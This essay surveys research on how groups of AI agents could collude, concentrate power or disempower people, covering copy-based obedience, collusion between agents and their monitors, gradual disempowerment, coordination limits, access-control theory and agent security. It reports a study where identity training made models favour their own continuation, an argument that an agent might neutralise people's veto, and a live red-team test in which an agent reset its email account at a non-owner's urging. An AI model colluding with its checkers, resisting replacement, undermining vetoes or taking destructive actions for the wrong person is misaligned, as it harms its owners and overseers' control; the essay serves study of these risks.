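If this training works, every copy refuses and the check is stronger than it was with people, but if it fails, it may fail in every copy at once. Suppose a ruler needs 90 of 100 soldiers to obey an order, and each soldier independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The ruler succeeds less than 1% of the time. With 100 copies that all decide alike, the ruler succeeds 80% of the time. Real soldiers take cues from one another, so the figure of less than 1% is too low. But unlike a general with an army, the ruler can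 test the order on a private copy, reword it until the copy obeys, and then give that version to all the others.

None of this requires the agents to want anything or break a limit, because the person in charge gives the copies a common purpose and they do the work. This version of the argument depends least on guesses about the inner life of AI systems.

### Senses in which two agents are "the same"

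Critics of the copies argument reply that sharing weights is only one way for two agents to be the same, and often not the one that matters for collusion. At least six kinds of sameness can come apart:

| What two agents share | Example | How it could help them collude |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | A payment agent and a fraud monitor that a developer adapted from one base model | They may have the same flaws and understand the same hidden signals |
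| Exact weights | Two instances of the payment agent | They respond alike to the same input |
| Context | A reviewer that continues the conversation in which the code was written | It can see any signal the writer left |
| Memory | Two agents that use one file of notes | One can leave a plan for the other |
| Reward in training | Two agents that earned a joint score | Training taught them to help each other |
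| Role in training | Two agents that both learned to write code | They have learned similar habits |

When a model debates a copy of itself, both sides have the same weights, but the developer can reward each side only for beating the other. Two models from rival companies could share no weights and still learn to cooperate if someone trained them on a shared score. To judge whether a checker will side with the agent it checks, a company would need to know about both agents' memory and training, as well as which model each runs on.

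A shared disposition can produce opposite goals. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of a model that is disposed to get the best price for its client, one copy will push for a low price and the other for a high one, much as two equally loyal lawyers may oppose each other in court. Copies can also disagree about facts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether an AI mind belongs to a model, an instance or a persona, notes that simultaneous instances of the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs.

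This reply works if the copies care only about their own clients or tasks, but it fails if training has also given them a goal that does not depend on whom they work for, such as keeping their model in use. The buyer's copy and the seller's copy would then share an interest, and each could guess that the other had it too.

Whether a model sees its copies as part of itself seems to depend on training. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five models whether an identical deployment running elsewhere was "me", and fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then trained five versions of each model, each on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to but expressed no wishes or plans. Versions that learned to identify with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, and those that identified with their goal did so 80% of the time. Versions that identified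 with a single running process never answered yes.

The definitions also changed what the models chose. Hao and Ho proposed shutting down a model's deployment and giving its work to a replacement. Models trained to identify with their weights approved 74% of the time if the replacement was identical and 18% if it was unrelated. Models without this training approved an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one. These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and no model had any means of copying or protecting itself. The results suggest that copies do not automatically treat one another as a single self, but that training on dialogues about identity could make them do so, perhaps without the developer intending to change their behaviour.

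## The case that people will hand over power with no limit broken

Some researchers think people could lose control to AI agents that want nothing for themselves and never break a rule. For example, a shop that lets its customer-service agent refund up to $50 may raise the limit to $500 next year because customers like quick answers. The year after, it may let the agent write the refund policy. The shop is entitled to make these changes and probably gains from each. If most organisations do the same, agents could end up making most of the decisions that matter, even though every agent had stayed within its limits.

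*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. It warns that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture "without any coordinated power-seeking", because machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role.

### Why institutions respond to people

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because institutions need their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people reliably only because of this need, so replacing human work would weaken the influence that comes from it.

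Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending gives firms a reason to make what workers want. If agents do the work, wages fall and firms have more reason to serve whoever still has money, such as investors, governments and other firms. People can still boycott a product, but a boycott does little damage if they have little to spend.

A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives its leaders a reason to keep them fairly content. A government that could run its offices with agents and fund itself by taxing AI profits would have less to fear from strikes or from people moving abroad. Elections might continue, but leaders would lose less by ignoring voters between elections.

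*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with "rentier states" such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, which rely mainly on oil income and so depend less on their citizens' work. The comparison fits political power better than living standards, since both countries are fairly rich but give their citizens little say in government. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as a counterexample, a democracy whose oil profits go into a fund that probably benefits most citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still depends on its people's work, so it doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing that work.

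Culture has also depended on people, because people had to create ideas and pass them on. Customs that left a community unable to feed itself tended to disappear along with the community. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and many people spend their days talking to AI companions, harmful ideas could spread without that check.

### Why the losses might reinforce one another

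If the economy alone stopped serving people, voters could elect a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of correction would get harder over time. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use the profits to lobby governments and persuade the public, and friendlier laws would increase their profits further. Voters who had come to see automation as natural or admirable would be less likely to object.

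Feedback of this kind can also work in people's favour. A responsive government can keep its citizens prosperous, and prosperous citizens can keep it responsive. The argument therefore needs a pressure strong enough to start the decline. For Kulveit and colleagues that pressure is competition, because they expect decision-makers who resist replacing people to lose out to those who don't.

### Why no firm would stop

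*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this competition for one industry. When a firm replaces a worker, it keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, so every firm in the industry loses some sales.

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when an agent does, so automating it saves *s* = $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in wages on the industry's products, so the industry loses *ℓ* = $35 in sales. If *N* = 10 firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the task loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

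The model also assumes that each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*. The share of tasks that each firm chooses to automate, and the share that would give all the firms together the highest profit, are

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*  and  (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

With *k* = $100, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although they would all do best if each automated 35%. Averaged over all its tasks, each firm gains about $1.16 per task compared with no automation. It would gain about $6.13 if every firm stopped at 35%.

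Firms that foresee the problem will still automate the extra tasks, because doing so is profitable whatever the other firms do. A voluntary agreement would fail for the same reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would raise living standards but leave the incentive unchanged, while a tax on each automated task, $31.50 in this example, would correct it. They also point to firms that seem to see the problem coming, such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

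The argument about power has the same structure, with influence in place of sales. A firm that lets agents run its purchasing gets all the benefit, while the loss of human influence over the economy is spread across everyone. Each firm controls only its own agents, so none controls the total. However, nobody has measured that loss the way the model measures lost sales, and new jobs have usually replaced those lost to earlier machines.

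### Loyal agents with rival owners

This argument applies even if the agents are not copies of one another. They could run on unrelated models, belong to rival companies, and never exchange a message. Buying a checker from a different developer can help guard against shared flaws, but it would not help here because every agent is doing what its owner wants.

Loyalty to one person can harm someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) placed a simulated AI assistant, its user and a bystander on computer-generated grids and measured how often helping the user reduced the bystander's ability to affect what happened. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and pursue its user's goal, the bystander lost influence in 96% of the grids. When the assistant instead tried to increase its user's influence, that fell to 27%. More capable assistants did not always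 do more damage. These are toy worlds with one bystander, but they show that an assistant can harm outsiders when it is only trying to help its user.

A single agent might reach a similar result without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent told to maximise human welfare could find it worthwhile to make people's veto over it ineffective, since losing the veto would barely reduce welfare as the agent measures it. People would keep their formal authority in both cases.

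### Whether owners and voters could take power back

Tom Davidson, who helped write the warning about AI-enabled coups, doubts that everyone would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some will still own companies and computers. Their AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. If people have most of the money, they also decide what the economy produces and which culture sells.

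Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group of people. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Most people would also lose influence in the outcome he expects, but somebody could still limit what the agents did in total.

Defenders reply that ownership depends on the state to enforce it, and that a person with no wages has nothing to fall back on if the state stops. Legal title can also outlast control. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems for a gradual loss of control.

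*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025) assumes that developers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when told to, though not every system in use has to be built that way. It describes eight ways people could still permanently lose influence. A country might depend so heavily on automated companies that switching them off would be a disaster. A company that used its off switch might lose its customers to one that never did. Each owner might want all the others to shut down their systems first. Some people might choose to give up the off switch because they had become attached to their AI systems or believed shutting them down was wrong.

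In the discussion below that post, David Manheim objected that nobody had defined the control people are supposed to lose. Even now, he argued, a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably make a company turn off a data centre. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* similarly argues that the theory depends on how well institutions serve people today, and that misjudging this would affect everything built on it. If people have less control than Kulveit and colleagues assume, they have less to lose, but they are also less able to correct the problem.

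In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the theory leaves out how people react. He says it includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back, sometimes before a technology arrives. Davidson also expects a slow decline to give people time to understand it and respond. This omission is probably the theory's weakest point, although a slow decline would also give companies and governments time to become dependent on their agents.

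### Whether aligned agents would warn people

If AI systems are honest and capable, their users can ask them where things are heading. Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and chief executives with truthful advisers could lose power by accident. Only a few companies and countries lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement.

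Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model suggests that having few decision-makers would not be enough to make them cooperate. The gap between what firms do and what would be best for them all is proportional to 1 − 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of firms. Two firms produce half of the largest possible gap and five produce 80% of it, even though they foresee the damage perfectly. But these firms choose only once, while Davidson's leaders can watch one another and change course, which makes cooperation much more plausible.

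Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and developers might stop offering models that say unwelcome things about AI. An agent in one country could not verify another country's agent without inspecting its training, which the other country might refuse for fear of spying. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

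Calling an agent "aligned" also leaves open whom it serves. If a government's agents are loyal to the state as an institution, the officials in charge may end up approving whatever the agents propose. If the agents are loyal to the president personally, the country has moved towards one-man rule. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps people correct it, would solve this problem. Such an AI would have to help people notice that they were losing control, which takes more than a working off switch.

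### Delegating tasks without delegating power

A manager can delegate a great deal of work and still keep the important decisions. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who left the coding and much of the technical review to agents. She alone decided which changes went into live use and which lessons the agents would carry into later work, and she kept the agents away from live data. She did not need to follow every coding decision, but she did need to know what each reviewing agent had checked and what its findings could prove, so adding another reviewer moved part of the oversight problem without removing it.

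This is good evidence that one careful person can separate tasks from authority, but it doesn't show that a busy company would. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If an agent narrows two hundred suppliers to three, the manager who chooses among them has the final say, but the agent may have made most of the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a reviewer needs time, knowledge and a practical ability to refuse, and that routine approval offers little protection.

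Competition puts pressure on these conditions. If an agent prepares a contract in a minute and a lawyer needs a day to review it, a company that skips the review can answer customers sooner than one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, raises the possibility that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output no longer reflects human values.

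Some critics question whether handing over power would be bad. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from AI that is better motivated and more competent than people. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, noted that the aristocracy declined during the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. Others doubt that people would lose so much power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and calls the case for expecting this speculative.

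### What the view predicts

If limits on each agent also limit the group, companies that enforce those limits well should keep control of the agents' combined power. If shared flaws are the main danger, companies that use unrelated models should be safer. Gradual disempowerment predicts that human influence could keep falling even in companies that do both. Growth in agents' permissions would not show which view is right, since it is consistent with all of them.

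People would keep the formal right to approve and overrule decisions but use it less and less, and firms that kept slow human checks would lose business to firms that dropped them. Governments that relied less on taxes from wages would become less responsive to voters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. The best evidence against their argument would be a large company or government that had left most of its decisions to agents for years, then took them back because people asked it to, and suffered no serious loss.

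## The case that coordination costs and outside resistance cap the total

A company that runs a thousand agents will get less than a thousand times as much done as it would with one. Some agents repeat work that others have finished or act on old information, and many wait for a person to sign a contract or a factory to deliver a part. Some researchers think obstacles like these limit the combined power of agents even where nobody has set a total cap. On this view, the number of agents a company can run is a poor predictor of how much they can change.

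### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society a great deal, but gradually. They distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (how far it can change the world around it). Patel (2026), in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came largely from the millions of people who carried out his orders.

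Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long chain of steps between a better model and any effect on society. Somebody has to turn the model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations or laws may have to change. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, as Narayanan notes in slides published by the World Bank. Changing an institution can take longest. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

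Many of these limits lie outside AI systems, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Adding agents would not remove them either. Suppose a new medicine takes 60 weeks of research that agents could do, followed by a 40-week trial with patients. Even an unlimited number of agents could only cut the total from 100 weeks to 40, making the project 2.5 times as fast. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take the prospect of superhuman AI much more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they agree that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for experiments, and that chip manufacturing cannot speed up without limit.

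Waiting slows each project, but a company with enough agents can run many projects at once. Some harmful projects also involve very little waiting. For example, an agent can steal a customer database without building a factory or getting a regulator's approval.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. An example in Narayanan and Kapoor's own guide supports both sides. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after OpenAI released them, but use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. One software update removed that barrier, but modernising air traffic control requires many organisations to agree.

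Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI systems without first aligning them. They say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", while AI Futures Project doubts that control alone is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader could accept their economic argument and reject this one about safety. The safety argument matters more for groups of agents, because slow adoption limits how many jobs companies give to agents but not what agents do with access they already have.

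### How coordination costs grow

Agents that work together also have to keep one another informed. If each of *n* agents can contact every other, the number of links between them is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Ten agents have 45 pairwise links and a hundred have 4,950, so a group ten times as large has 110 times as many links to maintain.

A simple model with invented figures shows how this could limit a group. Suppose *n* agents together produce work worth 100√*n* dollars an hour, because each new agent partly repeats what the others do, and each link costs $1 an hour to maintain. The group's net output is then

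100√*n* − *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Suppose one agent produces $100 of work an hour, a group's output grows with the square root of its size, and each pair of agents costs $1 an hour to coordinate. Fourteen agents then produce about $283 an hour after coordination costs, which is the most that a group organised this way can reach. With 36 agents, coordination costs $630 an hour, more than the $600 their work is worth.

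A hierarchy needs far fewer links. If each agent communicates only with its supervisor and its own subordinates, *n* agents have *n* − 1 links, however many layers there are. Net output becomes 100√*n* − (*n* − 1), which peaks at about $2,500 an hour with 2,500 agents. If better software cut the cost of a link from $1 to 10 cents, the best number of agents would rise to 250,000. The limit therefore depends heavily on how people organise the agents and what each link costs.

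The model leaves out some drawbacks of hierarchy. Messages lose detail as they pass through several layers, and a coordinator with too many subordinates can delay everyone else.

### Small teams in controlled studies

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table gives the change in average performance compared with a single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best:

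| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Minecraft planning, by contrast, is mostly a sequence of short steps. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, although neither job needed its own agent.

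Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The study's best-supported finding was that teams mostly stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The number of exchanges between agents rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power 1.7, so doubling the size of a team more than tripled its exchanges. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

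They also estimated how much extra work came from failures of coordination. By this measure, errors grew to 17.2 times the single-agent level when the agents worked separately, and to 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single-agent level.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether agents obey Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work can run at the same time on *s* machines, the work can go at most

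1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. When half of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of machines can more than double the speed. The researchers gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming tasks, and speeds generally stayed within this limit. When they assigned the tasks in advance, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent's. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was 0.88 times as fast, so working together slowed them down. Agents in these teams overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the parts they needed existed. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 in the teams with assigned tasks. But assigning tasks in advance had a cost too, because a team waited longer for its slowest member.

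Adding agents to a discussion can also make its answers worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues had up to eight copies of one model discuss exam questions. In abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They kept the text length constant in this test, so longer conversations alone don't explain the decline. However, they asked only 17 questions per subject and used old models.

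One likely cause is that agents copy one another. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave difficult number problems to 30 copies of a small model. The group produced as much variety as about six independent agents when each copy reconsidered its own answer, but only as much as 1.8 when the copies could see one another's answers. Only mixing different models raised this limit.

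Most of these studies test whether extra agents justify the resources they use, not whether a larger group does more. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, found that groups of about eight were the most economical for building web applications, but they measured how much text each agent processed, not how good the applications were. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers doubled a group to 20 agents. Efficiency fell for nearly every model, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most groups completed more tasks in total.

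### Large teams that succeeded

Groups of hundreds of agents have done better than the small studies would suggest. In *Agensh* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to reproduce complex software. Across five such tasks, one agent passed an average of 19% of the tests, 32 agents passed 27% and 128 agents passed 29%. On one of these tasks, reproducing the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024.

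These gains are compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, who divided a fixed amount of computing among their agents. The groups in *Agensh* had a fixed amount of time instead, so a larger group could use more computing. Returns still diminished quickly, with the last 896 agents adding only four percentage points on pandoc. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the same pattern for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose scores on 24-hour tasks kept rising as teams grew from one agent to a hundred, but by less and less. In *Avalon-M1*'s own study of agent organisations, code output grew more slowly than the number of agents and public messages grew faster, much as the simple model assumes.

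How a team allocates its computing can matter as much as how many agents it has. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested teams of up to sixteen workers under a lead agent. Teams beat single agents but cost much more to run. But a team that used expensive computing only where it helped most came close to the results of a team made up entirely of strong agents, at 70% lower cost.

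The largest group of agents behind a major result worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's group had about ten thousand agents running at once, according to *Avalon-M1*, and proved that solutions to a version of these equations with an outside force can break down in finite time. But people did much of the coordination that the small studies found so difficult for agents. They chose which variant of the problem each group worked on, moved agents from one problem to another and passed insights between groups. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much of the success came from the number of agents.

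In 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The old program already determined what the new one should do. Proofs have a similar advantage, since mathematicians or software can check each step. These successes are strong evidence that agents can do very large amounts of work when they are given a clear goal and a reliable way to check the result. They are weaker evidence that agents could organise themselves for a task that has neither, such as gaining influence over a government.

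### Whether agents will coordinate better than people

Genewein and colleagues think groups of agents may escape some of the limits on human organisations. As in Patel's imagined firm of copies, an AI chief executive might talk to every worker directly and need fewer layers of managers. They suggest that a group's intelligence could grow with its population and with how much its members interact, as long as it has enough computing power. The group's intelligence might even grow faster than the number of agents.

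Genewein and colleagues present this as a possibility and leave open whether copies of one model can achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts. In today's groups, they note, most of the gain comes from working in parallel, and specialisation is often superficial. A network of real specialists, like the one the patchwork hypothesis describes, would have more to gain from cooperation. They also accept that coordination costs rise as a group grows on a fixed budget. In their more optimistic case, specialisation saves resources, the group uses the savings to add agents, and those agents specialise further.

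The controlled studies are evidence against the idea that interaction alone makes a group smarter. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents became less varied when they saw one another's answers, and Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organising teams exchanged more messages but got less done. But the teams in both studies were small and most of Bertalanič and Fortuna's models were weak, so the results are only weak evidence about how thousands of more capable agents would perform.

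### Why an inefficient group can still do harm

Coordination costs limit how efficiently agents can work together, but that protects people only from harms that require efficiency. Suppose 500 agents each try to break into a different company, and each has a 1% chance of success. On average, five will succeed. The agents don't need to work together, so coordination costs don't slow them down. A firm would not keep a sales team that failed 99% of the time, but a thief might accept that failure rate because five break-ins could be enough.

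The best size for one team also doesn't limit the number of teams. In the simple model, a group in which everyone communicates does best with 14 agents. A thousand teams of 14, each with a different target and no communication with the others, would produce a thousand times as much as one team. Harm that adds up across teams, such as spending or spam, grows this way.

Poor coordination can itself cause damage. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, agents spoiled a programming exercise by overwriting one another's files. Agents that overwrote a hospital's records in the same way could do serious harm without any shared aim.

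The cost of wasted effort is also falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by at least 75% each year. At that rate, a project that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 or less in six years. A harmful project that is out of reach today only because a large group of agents wastes so much effort may soon become feasible.

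Outside resistance is the stronger part of the case because it does not weaken as computing gets cheaper. A bank can reject suspicious payments however many agents submit them. But banks, courts and regulators provide this resistance only while people maintain it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and say that many of the limits on AI's power should lie outside the AI systems. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe could weaken these limits. For example, a bank might drop its one-day hold on unusual payments because its customers prefer a faster rival.

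## Whether harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one

Banks and regulators can only resist actions they recognise as harmful, but a group of agents might do damage through steps that each look acceptable to whoever checks them. Computer scientists began studying how permissions combine in the 1970s, when many users shared one large computer. Their results still limit what anyone can guarantee about agents.

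### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table of who holds which right over what. Each row is a subject, meaning a person or program that can act, and each column is an object, such as a file. A small company that uses agents for hiring might have this one:

| | Applications | Interview notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | own, read | own, read |
| Scheduling agent | read | none |
| Screening agent | none | read |

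The table changes as people and programs use the system's commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone the right to read it.

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a subject could ever gain a given right it lacks, which they called the safety question. The answer is trivially yes if the hiring manager can share the interview notes, so they suggested first removing from the table of permissions everyone who can be trusted not to pass the right on. The company would delete the manager's row and then check whether any series of commands could still let the scheduling agent read the notes.

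### Why no general test exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

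1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right, which belongs to the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and adds others. When the machine reaches unused tape, the command creates a new subject.

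The right that stands for the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide the safety question in every case could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

A particular system may still leak no rights, and it may be possible to prove it safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the result to a known one about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers can still prove that their own grammar is not.

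An algorithm can answer the question for some restricted systems, such as those in which each command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for this kind but called such systems "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

Many agents can start other agents, so it matters whether forbidding this makes the problem easier. If no new subjects or objects can be created, the table has a fixed size, and a computer could in principle check every way of filling it in. But a table with 10 subjects, 20 objects and 3 kinds of right has 600 entries, each on or off, so there are 2^600 possible tables, or about 4 × 10^180. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The time needed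 probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. If a company stops its agents from creating other agents or files, or limits how many they can create, it therefore turns a problem that no general method can solve into one that can be solved but may take far too long.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, neither of which overturns its main result. The proof for single-operation commands assumed that deleting a right could never help to cause a leak. But under the original paper's definition, a leak occurs when a subject loses a right and then regains it. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and reached the same conclusion. The other error was in a method for turning a question about one particular file into the general question. They showed with a different proof that no algorithm can always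 answer the question about a particular file either.

They also proposed a definition they find more natural, under which a system is unsafe only if a right ends up somewhere it was not at the start. No algorithm can decide every case under this definition either. The new definition ignores a right that a command grants and withdraws in a single step, whereas the 1976 definition counts it because a program could copy the file in between. The 1976 definition has an advantage for agents, because they can copy a customer list in very little time.

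### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The safety question is about where rights can spread, but a program can also do harm without any rights spreading. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the standard example, which comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the computer can run. A user could name a file in which the compiler would write debugging information. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the directory where the statistics were kept. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

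One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the output file for debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

The compiler had authority from two sources. It wrote debugging information for the user, who had no right to access the billing file, and it wrote statistics for Tymshare, which had given it access to the whole directory. When it opened a file, it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using, so Hardy called it a confused deputy.

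Simple repairs did not work well. The compiler could have blocked debugging output to that directory, but some users might have had a legitimate reason to put it there. It could have blocked debugging output only to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs turned out to need more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

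Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability identifies a file and allows its holder to use it, and a program passes it along with a request. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A user without a capability for the billing file would have nothing to pass on. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics file, so it could not apply Tymshare's authority to the user's request by mistake.

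An access matrix could have revealed the problem, but only if it had included users' ability to write files through the compiler. Harrison and colleagues show how to represent a subject that reads a file through another subject, but Tymshare's engineers had not noticed that users could write files indirectly.

### Agents as deputies

An AI agent is in the compiler's position whenever it has its owner's access and reads text from somebody else. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, treats this as an instance of Hardy's problem. Someone who manipulates an agent with tools can cause a bad action rather than just the bad answer they would get from a chatbot. The survey adds that the risk is worse when the agent has broad or long-lasting permissions that its task does not require.

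Capabilities solve less of the problem for agents than they did for compilers. Tymshare's programmers knew in advance which of the compiler's outputs was for the user. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and tool results all as text, and must work out which requests to follow. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* traces every documented attack on agents' use of tools in its sample to agents planning with tool results that have no label showing how far to trust them. If an agent has one capability for reading the customer list and another for sending email, a stranger may still persuade it to use both.

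*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a live test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of such agents misbehave over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. They had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted use of the command line on their own virtual computers.

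One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a password secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm, and then reset it, losing access to its mail. Ash did ask for approval before taking this drastic step, but it asked someone who had no authority over it.

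The lack of that tool did not protect Ash's owner, because Ash could use its general control of the computer to do something more destructive. A company that removes a tool from an agent therefore also has to consider what the agent can do by combining the remaining tools.

Shapira and colleagues found at least ten serious security breaches, but they were trying to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are. Their setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the study is much better evidence about agents that serve the wrong person than about agents that plan harm themselves.

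### When every step is allowed

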